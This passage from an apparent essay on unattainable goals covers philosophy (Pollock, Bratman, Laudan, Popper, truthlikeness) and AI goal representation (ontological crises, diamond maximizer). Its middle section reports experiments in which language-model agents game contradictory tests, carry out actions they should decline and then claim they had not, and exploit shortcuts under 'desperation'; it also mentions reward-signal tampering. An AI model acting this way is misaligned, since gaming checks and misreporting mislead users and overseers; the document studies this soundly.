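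There is no best shortfall either, since 0.001 would give her better wine than 0.01. This problem seems less serious than it sounds, because the same objection applies to any number she picks and so can't show that she picked badly. She would also have to wait another 900 days to gain 0.009. But satisficing doesn't explain why she should stick to her plan. On day 100, waiting one more day would still gain her about 0.0001, so if she is willing to reconsider each morning, she will always have a reason to keep waiting.

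A deadline solves both parts of the problem. If the drinker must open the bottle by day 30, then day 30 is the best day, and when it comes she has nothing to gain by waiting. The deadline doesn't have to be a fixed date. Suppose there is a 1% chance each night that the bottle breaks. Then the expected value of planning to open it on day n is

0.99ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − 1/n).

This is highest on days 10 and 11, at about 0.82, and falls to about 0.37 by day 100. Agents that can die and whose bottles can break therefore seldom face Pollock's problem in its pure form. A deadline that an agent sets for itself doesn't limit waiting in the same way, because the agent can also extend it.

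Deadlines can matter even when the goal looks modest. Bostrom has pointed out that an agent that wants exactly one million paperclips may keep recounting them, because it might have miscounted. Each recount could raise its confidence, say from 99.9% to 99.99%, but none would make it certain. So an achievement goal can behave like the wine even after the agent has achieved it. If the goal is to have a million paperclips by midnight, the agent can stop counting then, because nothing it does afterward can affect whether it succeeded.

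Another solution is for the drinker to bind herself in advance, for instance by giving the bottle to a butler with orders to open it on day 100. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed binding in a 2004 paper on infinite decisions. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within a finite period. She likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden. No single piece affects whether the total is infinite, so she is better off taking each one, whatever she does about the others. If she follows this reasoning for every piece, she will be expelled. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue that Eve should commit herself to some large finite number of pieces if she can. If she can't, she may be expelled even though none of her individual choices was irrational.

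Binding keeps the drinker to a plan, but she still has to choose the day, and for that she needs something like satisficing. It may also help to choose between whole policies rather than between today and tomorrow. Waiting until tomorrow looks right each day, but she can see on the first day that a policy of always waiting is worth nothing, because she would never drink. An artificial agent that runs a policy its designers fixed in advance is already bound in this sense, whether or not the policy is a good one.

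### Why a planner drops a goal it thinks is impossible

Michael Bratman's theory of intention, from the 1980s, explains why people usually give up on what they believe is impossible. Someone who intends to be in Boston on Monday treats that as settled and plans around it, so she can book a hotel there and turn down a lunch in Chicago. If she believed she couldn't get there, those plans would rest on something she thought was false. Bratman therefore holds that a rational agent's intentions must be consistent with one another and with her beliefs.

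Bratman holds that an agent's intentions must be consistent with her beliefs, but he doesn't think that everything she aims at must meet this requirement. In his best-known example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target, and she wins a prize if she hits either. The games are linked, so she knows she can't hit both. It still makes sense for her to aim at both, because that gives her the best chance of hitting one. Bratman concludes that she is trying to hit each target but doesn't intend to hit either. If she intended to hit one, then by symmetry she would intend to hit the other too, and her intentions would be inconsistent with her beliefs.

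So an aim can guide what somebody does without being an intention. The example doesn't quite show that an impossible aim can do this, because each target can be hit and only hitting both is impossible. But it suggests that the idea of a perpetual motion machine might still guide the inventor's work, even if she can't intend to build one once she believes nobody can.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned parts of Bratman's theory into a formal logic in 1990. In their logic, an agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is not yet true, chooses futures in which p will be true, and keeps choosing them at least until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. The agent can choose only futures that its beliefs allow. If it comes to believe that p will never be true, p isn't true in any of those futures, so by the logic's definition of a goal, p can no longer be one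 of its goals.

Within this logic, something like the fourth premise of the argument about unattainable goals is true, but only for achievement goals that the agent itself firmly believes to be impossible. An inventor who thinks her magnets have a 0.02 chance of working can still choose futures in which they work, and an inventor who wants to lose less energy can choose futures in which she loses less.

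Cohen and Levesque also use a story to show the danger of letting agents drop impossible goals. A man asks his robot, Willie, for his last bottle of beer. Willie fetches the bottle, then deliberately smashes it. Willie explains to the manufacturer that it may drop a commitment that has become impossible, and that smashing the last bottle made it impossible to bring the man his beer.

The competence inequality excludes Willie's trick because it compares policies by their chance of success from the start. Before Willie touched the bottle, the best policy would almost certainly have delivered the beer, and smashing the bottle had no chance of doing so. Once the bottle is smashed, every policy does equally badly, but Willie has already failed. An agent that checks at each moment only whether its goal is still possible will miss that failure.

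Chin and colleagues count "giving up" at the first failed goal as a way of losing control, alongside the loop of unobtainable goals. On their account, an agent can also have control at one level and lack it at another. This fits the inventor fairly well. She can't reliably achieve her highest goal, but she can set a lower-level goal of a 3% loss, achieve it, and then set another. Bratman's rules and those of Cohen and Levesque could apply to each of these lower-level goals without settling what she should do about the highest one.

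### Language models with impossible tasks

Researchers have recently given language models many impossible tasks. These tasks are instructions from a user, not final goals, and a model may have a further goal, such as producing an answer that people will rate highly. Still, the experiments show what some existing agents do when they cannot succeed.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts two established sets of programming tasks, LiveCodeBench (short algorithmic problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to large programs with many files). Each task has a written specification and tests that check the result. The researchers used a language model to change the tests so that they contradicted the specification. If a function should return 4, for example, a test might require 5. In some versions the new test replaced the old one, and in others the program had to pass both. The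 researchers told the agents to follow the specification, to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to alter the tests. An agent could therefore pass only by violating the specification, and the researchers call the proportion of tasks it passed its cheating rate.

The agent can't both do what the specification asks and pass the tests, but it can often pass the tests alone, which is a reachable proxy for doing both. GPT-5 passed the tests this way in 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a replaced test, 54% of those with contradictory tests, and only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a replaced test. The remaining runs, which scored zero, include some where the agent kept trying and failed rather than sensibly stopping.

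Small changes to the instructions had large effects on the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with a looser prompt to implement the function, and 1% with instructions to stop and explain any faulty test. The rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from more than 85% to 33%. The wording mattered less on the harder SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting agents try again after a failed attempt raised the average rate from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

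The researchers also let agents submit a phrase to end the task and call for a human. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

The competence inequality helps explain why giving an agent an acceptable way to stop might work. An agent whose only goal is impossible has no more reason to stop than to continue, because both have a zero chance of success. *General agents contain world models* describes a maintenance robot that must either fix a machine or find an engineer and report that the machine is broken. Suppose the machine is beyond repair, but the robot could find the engineer 90% of the time. Its best chance of success is then 0.9 instead of zero, so if δ is 0.1, a competent robot must report the fault at least 81% of the time. Offering GPT-5 an acceptable way to stop may have changed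 its task similarly, but this is only an interpretation, and it doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.1 hardly responded.

The computer-use agents that Shayegani and colleagues tested often carried on with infeasible tasks. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, explicitly told models to judge whether a task was feasible before starting it, and to answer STOP if it wasn't. To make impossible tasks, they had three strong models complete ordinary ones, found the tools that every successful run had used, and took those tools away. This produced 1,036 tasks. Two human annotators checked 283 and confirmed that 94.7% of those were infeasible.

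The nine models still went ahead with many of these tasks, from an average of 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for a small Qwen model. Going ahead used two to five times as much text as stopping early. The best remedy was to have one model plan the work and another carry it out. With a mid-sized Qwen model as planner, the rate fell to 2.6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner must list what the task needs before either model acts, and so detects sooner that something is missing. Larger Qwen models stopped more often, but the largest Llama 3.1 model stopped less often than the next largest because it kept looking for alternatives.

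The results are harder to interpret because some of the paper's figures conflict. According to the paper, models sometimes completed the impossible tasks correctly, perhaps because they had memorized the answers from published benchmarks. But for all nine models, the number of these successes equals the number of tasks on which the model failed to stop. Taken literally, this would mean that models succeeded every time they went ahead, which contradicts the paper's figures for the cost of failed runs. If many of the successes are real, a model that ignored the instruction to stop may sometimes have been right that it could give the answer.

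Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and decline the other. A test with only impossible tasks would give a perfect score to an agent that always declined. On average, the models made the right choice on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but on only 59.1% of those they should have declined. The tasks to decline include risky and ambiguous requests as well as impossible ones.

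When the right response was to decline, the agents refused properly or asked for clarification in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8% they stopped without explaining why, and in 19.7% they delivered a result anyway. In the remaining 2.6% they did what they shouldn't have done and then claimed they hadn't. Some agents cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

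The kind of obstacle made a large difference. Agents did best when the impossible version of a task lacked a suitable tool, and handled both the possible and impossible versions correctly about 67% of the time. When the impossible version had conflicting constraints, they got both versions right 33% of the time. They nearly always completed the consistent version, but declined the contradictory one only 41% of the time. A task with a missing tool resembles perpetual motion, which the world doesn't allow, and a task with conflicting constraints resembles the largest prime, which contradicts itself. Agents did worse on the contradictions even though they can find them just by reading the instructions. Perhaps an agent is more likely to notice a missing tool because it has to look for the tool, whereas it can satisfy one of two conflicting constraints and forget about the other.

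An agent can notice an obstacle and still go ahead with the task. Liu and colleagues found that when an obstacle came to light only during a task, the agent had already seen the relevant information before going ahead in 74% of the failures. Models that were better at completing tasks did not reliably decline more of the tasks they should have declined. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks it should have declined (79.0%) than on those it should have carried out (76.5%).

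Newer models may be less inclined to settle for a proxy, though the evidence is patchy. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model exploited shortcuts on impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when prompted not to. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 are 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible computer-use tasks, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the prompt, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

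A model's internal state may also influence whether it looks for a shortcut. Anthropic found patterns of activity in a Claude model that correspond to concepts of emotions. According to The Decoder, researchers gave the model coding problems that it couldn't solve legitimately, and in one example the pattern for desperation grew stronger as its attempts failed. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the model more likely to exploit a shortcut, while strengthening the pattern for calm made it less likely. Anthropic suggests that training models not to associate failed tests with desperation might reduce the behaviour. The company doesn't claim that the model feels anything. If repeated failure changes a model's internal state, and that state changes what the model does next, then failing at an impossible task can affect the model's behaviour.

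Many of the agents in these experiments ended up pursuing something attainable, such as a passing test. A defender of the fourth premise could say that the attainable goal was guiding them all along, but the impossible task strongly influenced which attainable goal they pursued. An agent that couldn't satisfy both the specification and the tests worked on that program and those tests, rather than on something unrelated. When researchers described the same impossible task in different words, GPT-5 went from nearly always choosing the proxy to almost never choosing it.

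## Is it rational to pursue an ideal that cannot be reached?

A goal may guide a person well and still be foolish to have. An inventor pursuing perpetual motion could spend forty years building flywheels that each run a little longer than the last, and her friends might reasonably wonder whether she should have wanted something else. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan had a similar worry about scientists who aim at the truth.

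### Laudan's three kinds of utopian aim

Laudan wrote *Science and Values* (1984) partly to show that scientists can argue rationally about what science is for. He treated the rules of scientific method as conditional advice, such as "if you want reliable predictions, test your theory on new cases". Experience can show whether the advice works, but someone still has to decide whether to want reliable predictions. *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* (Armando Cíntora, 1999) gives the example of a creationist who wants theories that agree with a literal reading of the Torah. If all aims were equally legitimate, the creationist's methods would be as legitimate as a geologist's. Laudan therefore needed grounds for rejecting some aims, and one of his grounds was that an aim is utopian.

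According to Laudan, an aim can be utopian in three ways:

- It is demonstrably utopian if logic or the laws of nature, as we understand them, rule out achieving it. Perpetual motion is an example, and so is certainty about a law that covers an infinite universe.
- It is semantically utopian if its advocates can't describe it clearly. Laudan thought that most scientists who value simplicity or elegance are in this position.
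- It is epistemically utopian if its advocates can describe it but have no criterion for telling whether they have achieved it. Laudan's example is truth, in the sense of correspondence to the facts.

He objects that none of the three helps anyone choose means. A scientist can find out which of two methods predicts eclipses better by checking the predictions against the eclipses. She can't find out which method has more often led to true theories, because nobody has a list of true theories to check against. In *Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan recalls that philosophers had assumed there was a unique means of achieving each traditional goal of science, and complains that these means "are not available to us".

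Robert Nozick held a similar view in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). On his account, a rational person does not have desires that she knows are impossible to fulfil, or goals that she knows she cannot reach by any feasible route, however long.

The ban on demonstrably utopian aims is the easiest to accept. *Epistemic Values in Science* calls it completely sound but very limited in scope, and finds the charge against truth very controversial. Cíntora points out that we have fallible ways of telling that a theory is false, and fallible signs that it may be true, such as agreement among investigators. Laudan's charge therefore seems to require an infallible criterion, or at least one that everybody accepts. Few ordinary goals would pass that test. For example, parents who want their children to be happy have no infallible criterion of happiness.

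### Approaching without arriving

Cíntora (2008), in *¿Pueden los ideales ser racionales?*, replies to Laudan and Nozick that promoting a goal is different from achieving it. Perfect social justice may be impossible for creatures as weak as we are, but we can think of many actions that would bring us nearer to it. He reserves the word "ideal" for a valuable goal that nobody can reach but that people can approach without any known limit. He thinks giving up an ideal because one can't have all of it is like throwing a tantrum, though he grants that it may be irrational to pursue a goal that nobody can even approach.

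Whether a goal is approachable in this sense can depend on what the person wants it for. An ancient problem, squaring the circle, is to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle, using only a compass and a straightedge. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible. But one can construct a square whose area is 355/113 square metres, which differs from the area of a circle with a radius of one metre by about a quarter of a square millimetre, and one can get closer still. That would be accurate enough for a carpenter, but a geometer who wanted an exact construction would have made no progress, because an inexact one was never hard to find.

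Laudan could also say that a sensible reformer would replace perfect justice with an attainable goal close to it. Cíntora answers that we don't know how to weaken an ideal without losing what made it attractive. For example, if complete self-knowledge is impossible, it is unclear how much would be enough. In *Utopian Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) cautiously defends such goals and mentions Sweden's Vision Zero, a traffic safety policy whose goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. If the government had aimed at 150 deaths a year instead, the target would give it no reason to do more once it reached that number, although each remaining death would be as bad as the ones it had prevented. It could choose a lower target, but its reason would presumably be that it wanted no deaths at all.

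Still, the Swedish government doesn't strictly need the number zero. The graded objective "fewer deaths are better" ranks the possible numbers of deaths in the same order, and doesn't refer to an outcome that may never happen. An ideal is harder to drop when we can't describe improvement without mentioning it. Truth seems to be such an ideal, because a scientist who wants theories closer to the truth can't explain what she wants without mentioning truth.

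### What striving is worth

Other defences of ideals don't depend on getting closer to them. Laudan remarks that we usually regard people who earnestly attempt the impossible as "bizarre, if not pathological". Cíntora replies that we also revere some of them. On the usual reading, Socrates stayed in Athens to die because he wanted to be entirely true to his own sense of justice, even though no human being can achieve complete integrity. Cíntora's other examples include Soviet dissidents of the 1950s. Psychiatrists took their struggle for political freedom as a sign of insanity.

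The dissidents are a better example of how badly people judge what is impossible, since the Soviet Union collapsed within about forty years. Admiration also isn't much evidence of rationality, because we can admire the courage of an explorer who dies looking for the fountain of youth and still think he shouldn't have gone.

Cíntora's more interesting argument turns Nozick's own theory against him. Nozick thought that an act can be worth doing partly for what it stands for, and called this its symbolic utility. He gave it a term of its own in his formula for the value of an act A:

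DV(A) = w₁ · CEU(A) + w₂ · EEU(A) + w₃ · SU(A).

The first term counts what the act would probably cause, the second counts what the act is evidence for, and the third is its symbolic utility. The agent sets the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. In Nozick's example, acting ethically can symbolize being a rational creature that gives laws to itself. If so, Cíntora argues, striving for perfect justice can symbolize being the kind of person one wants to be, and it can be rational even if perfect justice is impossible. Such striving may also give people a lasting self-respect they need for a good life.

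Cíntora seems right that Nozick can't consistently accept symbolic utility and also reject every impossible goal. But symbolic utility justifies too much. Saint Simeon Stylites lived on a column for decades in search of salvation, and Cíntora suggests that this was reasonable given what Simeon and his contemporaries believed and admired. By the same argument, a mathematician could rationally look for the largest prime number if the search symbolized his devotion to mathematics, even though he can't get any nearer to it. The argument also makes striving valuable, which is something a person can do, so it gives Simeon a reason to stay on the column without showing that salvation is a sensible goal.

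In *The Uneasy Union of Ideality and Pragmatism in Inquiry*, Nicholas Rescher (2008) holds that ideals are by nature unrealizable, but defends them because the guidance they give can be of enormous practical benefit. This defence covers even some goals that nobody can approach. In 1669 the alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus by boiling down urine while looking for the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn other metals into gold. But many other alchemists discovered nothing and ruined themselves, so Rescher's defence has to be made case by case.

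An ideal that is worth pursuing for its benefits can still be a final goal, not only an instrumental one. For example, a doctor may advise a patient to take up running for his health, and the patient may come to want to run a marathon for its own sake. The benefits explain why it is good that he has this final goal, but he doesn't think about them on the last mile, and if he had thought only about his health, he might have stopped after ten miles.

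### Kant's ideas and Peirce's final opinion

Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of regulative ideals, which are ends that direct our efforts although we never expect to reach them. *Kant's Ideas of Reason* describes his "ideas of reason" as concepts of totalities or unconditioned wholes, such as the systematic unity of nature or the highest good. We never experience such a whole. Dorothy Emmet argues in *Regulative Ideals* (1994) that Kant rejects the supposed grounds for these ideas but allows us to treat them, for practical purposes, as if they existed.

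The unity of nature is one such ideal. A physicist who has one law for falling apples and another for the orbits of planets can assume that both follow from a more general law, and look for it. Newton found that law, and a physicist can then look for one that covers both gravity and electricity. Kant compares an idea of this kind to an imaginary point, beyond anything we can experience, where lines seem to converge. Experience cannot support a claim to know that nature is a complete unity, but a physicist can still follow the rule "look for a more general law" at every stage.

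So a regulative ideal can guide what the physicist tries next even if she has no idea how much remains to be done. This helps answer Laudan's complaint that utopian aims don't select means, but it doesn't show that the ideal leads in a good direction, since a more general theory may also be more badly wrong. Emmet also warns that political idealists who believe their ideals are achievable too easily become cynics when they find out otherwise.

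In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce tried to connect the direction with a destination by explaining truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates would eventually agree. An astronomer today may never hold that final opinion, but she can help others reach it, much as a mason can work on a cathedral that he won't see finished. Peirce's account doesn't escape Laudan's third charge, because nobody could be sure that an agreed opinion was final. It also raises the question of what it means for opinions to get nearer to the final one. The numbers 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 get nearer to 1 because the distance from 1 shrinks each time, but W. V. O. Quine objected in 1960 that "nearer than" is defined for numbers and not for theories.

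### Popper's definition and why it fails

Karl Popper thought he could supply the missing definition. He believed that our scientific theories are probably all false, but he still wanted to say that science makes progress. He wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity, though not true, is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's (Johansson 2016, *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*).

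Popper's definition sorts the consequences of a theory A into true ones, its truth content A_T, and false ones, its falsity content A_F. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if

B_T ⊆ A_T and A_F ⊆ B_F,

and at least one of the two sets differs between the theories. In other words, A has all of B's true consequences and no false ones that B lacks, and it does better than B on at least one count. For true theories this works quite well, since a true theory gets closer to the whole truth as it implies more.

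In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, under Popper's definition of truthlikeness, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short proof. Let A and B both be false, and let f be a false consequence of A. A could be closer to the truth than B in only two ways.

Suppose first that A implies some truth a that B doesn't. Then A also implies "a and f", which is false. B can't imply "a and f", because it would then imply a. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, and A isn't closer to the truth than B.

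Now suppose that B implies some falsehood g that A doesn't. The statement "if f then g", which in logic means that f is false or g is true, is true because f is false. B implies this statement because B implies g. A can't imply it, because A implies f and would then also imply g. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, and again A isn't closer.

Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast is "cold, rainy and windy" and another is "cold, dry and windy". The first looks better because it correctly predicts rain. But it implies the falsehood "cold and rainy", which the second does not, so Popper's definition can't rank the first forecast above the second.

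Comparing only the true consequences would not save the definition, because any false theory could then get closer to the truth by claiming more, whatever it claimed. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper reacted to the theorem by saying that a precise definition wasn't necessary. That may be reasonable for many words, but it is less reasonable here, since Popper had introduced the definition to show that talk of getting closer to the truth made sense at all.

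### Counting errors

Later philosophers started from how closely a possible state of the world resembles the actual one. In the weather example, a complete forecast's distance from the truth is the number of errors it contains. "Cold, rainy and windy" has one error and "cold, dry and windy" has two, so the first is closer, which is the result Popper wanted but couldn't get.

A theory that leaves several possibilities open needs a further rule for combining their distances from the truth, and philosophers disagree about which one to use. Tichý and Graham Oddie take the average. Ilkka Niiniluoto averages the smallest distance with the sum of all the distances. Both rules can rank one false theory above another, and a good false theory above an empty truth such as "it will rain or it won't".

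The averaging rule and Niiniluoto's rule disagree about other cases. The solar system has 8 planets, so "there are 8, 9 or 20 planets" and "there are 8 or 20" are both true, and the second is stronger because it rules out 9. The average distance from the truth is 13/3, or about 4.3, for the first statement and 12/2 = 6 for the second, so averaging puts the stronger statement further from the truth. Niiniluoto's rule gives 6.5 for the first and 6 for the second, so it puts the stronger statement closer. But his rule also puts "cold, dry and still" closer to the truth than "cold and dry" when the weather is none of these, which is odd because the longer statement only adds a third mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) discusses these and several other rules, and none of them satisfies everybody.

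Miller raised a more serious difficulty. Suppose that some people describe the weather with two unfamiliar words. They call it "minnesotan" when it is either hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" when it is either hot and windy or neither. With "hot" and these two words they can describe every kind of weather that we can. The actual weather is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. But they count errors differently:

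| Forecast | Errors in our terms | Errors in their terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

The forecast that ranks best in our language ranks worst in theirs. We can't dismiss their words as artificial combinations of ours, because they can define "rainy" as "hot and minnesotan, or neither" and dismiss our words for the same reason.

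One reply is that some properties are more real than others, and that a mature science would show which. Another is that the two languages don't express the same propositions, because a proposition's identity depends partly on which others lie next to it. Miller found a similar reversal for numerical predictions. Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, proposes resolving it by accounting for the errors and uncertainties in all observations and predictions.

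For most practical purposes, people's interests determine which language to count errors in. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella cares whether it will rain, not whether the weather is minnesotan. A scientist who wants the truth for its own sake has no practical decision to guide her choice, so she needs some other reason to prefer one language. Whether there is such a reason seems to me to remain an open question.

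Laudan and others also argued that a measure of closeness would be useless even if we had one. If we can find out the truth, we don't need the measure, and if we can't, we don't know how far away we are. But people estimate quantities that they can't observe all the time. Suppose an astronomer is 60% confident that there are 8 planets and 40% confident that there are 9. She is certain that "10" and "20" are both wrong, yet she can work out how far off she expects each to be:

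- for "10", 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6
- for "20", 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 11 = 11.6

So she can rationally prefer one theory to another while believing that both are false. This answers much of Laudan's case against truth as an aim, since she can judge progress without a criterion for telling whether she has reached the truth. The answer works less well for fundamental physics, where nobody can list the possible final theories, let alone assign them probabilities.

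### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Cíntora suggests that we can approach even an obscure ideal by removing what is opposed to it, as when we seek wisdom by avoiding foolishness, or truth by eliminating error. This is often good advice, but it can fail. Suppose an astronomer believes that there are either 7 planets or 100, and then learns, correctly, that there are more than 7. She has eliminated an error, but she now believes that there are 100. Since there are actually 8, the average distance of her candidate answers from the truth has risen from 46.5 to 92.

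Economists know a practical version of this as the problem of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one condition of an ideal economy is out of reach, meeting more of the other conditions may do harm. Suppose that in an ideal paint market, sellers compete and also pay for the pollution they cause. The actual market has one seller, who pays nothing for pollution. When q tonnes are on sale, a further tonne is worth about 10 − q to buyers. Each tonne costs 2 to make and does 5 worth of damage to the river. The net benefit to everyone of making Q tonnes is then

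(10 − 2 − 5)Q − Q²/2 = 3Q − Q²/2.

The monopolist makes the most profit by selling 4 tonnes, which gives a net benefit of 4. If the government introduces competition and does nothing about pollution, the price falls to 2, sales rise to 8 tonnes, and the net benefit falls to −8. If it leaves the monopoly alone and charges 5 per tonne for pollution, the monopolist sells only 1.5 tonnes, and the net benefit falls to about 3.4. If it does both, sales are 3 tonnes and the net benefit is 4.5, the highest possible. Either reform alone makes the market more like the ideal but reduces the net benefit.

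A reformer who counted the features that her market shared with the ideal would therefore choose badly. She needs to know what makes the ideal good so that she can judge the alternatives by that standard. She also needs to know whether the ideal is attainable, so Laudan has a point. If she can get both reforms, she should accept a bad year or two between them. If the pollution charge will never pass, she should leave the monopoly alone, though she would still be right that a competitive market with clean rivers would be better.

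## Does a final goal keep its meaning as the agent learns?

An alchemist who wanted the philosopher's stone described his goal in terms of a theory of matter that chemists later gave up. If he had lived to learn modern chemistry, which recognizes no such substance, he would have had to work out what he still wanted. He might have accepted a particle accelerator, which can turn a tiny amount of another metal into gold at enormous cost, or decided that there had never been anything to look for.

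He would have been in an ontological crisis, which occurs when an agent's goal uses terms that its improved world model no longer contains. An agent with an unattainable final goal is especially exposed to such crises because it never finishes and so has more time to learn. Even if it can represent its goal at the start, as the inventor can represent perpetual motion, it might lose that ability as it learns.

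Learning can change how an agent represents its goal, what the goal refers to, or what the agent does, and these don't always change together. Suppose a collector wants to own a painting by Rembrandt. If she reads his biography, she represents her goal in more detail, but the same paintings would satisfy it. If she learns that one of his pupils painted the work she was about to buy, her behaviour changes, but the same paintings would still satisfy her goal. What the goal refers to changes only if she starts to count the pupils' paintings as Rembrandts too, and this needn't affect what she does if none of those paintings is for sale.

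### Translating a goal into a new model

Suppose an agent has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical physics with a quantum model that may not include atoms. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that the agent can't plan for its goal until it has translated the goal into the new model.

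A goal about the agent's own sensor readings would avoid the problem, because a new theory doesn't change which readings are possible. AIXI, a theoretical agent with enormous computing power, has this kind of goal because it maximizes a reward signal it receives. But the agent's builders care about the room, not the signal, and the agent might tamper with the signal, so de Blanc looks for a way to translate goals about the world.

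His method starts with a utility function U, which gives a number to each state t of the old model. He then looks for a translation φ that turns each state s of the new model into a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

V(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t), summed over the old states t.

The translation should depend only on how the two models work, not on the names of their states. To test a candidate translation, de Blanc takes a state of the new model, translates it into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action would do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. He runs the same test in the other direction, and also compares what the two models predict the agent will sense. A program then adjusts the translations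 to reduce the total mismatch as far as it can.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the program was roughly this:

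| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

In the old model, square 4 was worth 1 and the others were worth nothing. In the new model, square 5 is worth 1 instead, so the agent walks to the right end, as hoped.

The translation is harder to judge if the agent had instead wanted to stand on square 3 of the old corridor. That square was both the third from the left and the one next to the right end, but in the new corridor these are different squares. The same translation gives the five squares the values 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent would stand next to the right end. Nothing in the old goal favoured this over the third square from the left, because the agent had never had to distinguish them.

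De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it needs too much computation for large ones. It also produces an answer even when nothing in the new model is what the agent wanted, because every state of the new model has to correspond to some mixture of old states.

### What is a carbon atom?

Even a goal that sounds precise can depend on a theory. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* describes an agent that wants as much diamond as possible. A carbon atom, defined as any nucleus with six protons, counts as diamond while it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's score grows with the number of such atoms and how long they stay bonded.

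Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical agent whose programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. In the agent's world model, an atom has no parts, and a carbon atom is an object of type 6. The programmers tell the agent to maximize the number of type-6 objects that bond to exactly four others. The agent then sees the results of nuclear physics experiments.

A person would conclude that carbon atoms have nuclei and go on making diamonds. But this agent can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such universe that explains the experiments contains an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, in a universe that doesn't exist, and would place no value on real diamonds.

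Arbital notes that this agent behaves exactly like one that believes in nuclear physics but values every universe with nuclei equally. In either case, the goal doesn't rank the outcomes the agent can actually bring about. According to the fourth premise of the argument about unattainable goals, such goals fail in this same way. But making diamonds is possible, and the failure here comes from how the programmers connected the goal to the world model.

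People don't usually lose their goals in this way. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word such as "water" or "gold" refers to whatever substance the familiar samples consist of, even if speakers have false beliefs about it. On this view, a chemist in 1850 who knew nothing of protons could want diamonds and still want the same thing after reading a modern textbook. Learning would change how he represented carbon but not what he was referring to. The agent's goal, however, is defined only by a type of object in one model, with no samples to fix what it refers to.

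This supports Harnad, since an agent that could recognize diamonds could still use that ability to identify them when its theory changed. Arbital similarly suggests defining diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. (Asking for the pictures themselves would not work, because the agent could hold a photograph in front of its camera.) But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the lamp and the photographer, and the agent would have to know which one its programmers meant.

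Arbital also suggests searching each new model for things with the right structure, such as things that bond to four others of the same kind. The description would need more detail, because the atoms in a silicon crystal also bond this way. With enough detail, the agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed.

New knowledge can also create borderline cases. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. The definition above covers carbon-14 because whoever wrote it knew about neutrons and allowed any number of them. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have decided whether carbon-14 counts, so their agent would have to. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people have to answer once they think of a person's mind as made of parts that other animals partly share. The decision about chimpanzees could matter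 a great deal, but the one about carbon-14 would hardly affect the agent's behavior, since at most about one natural carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14.

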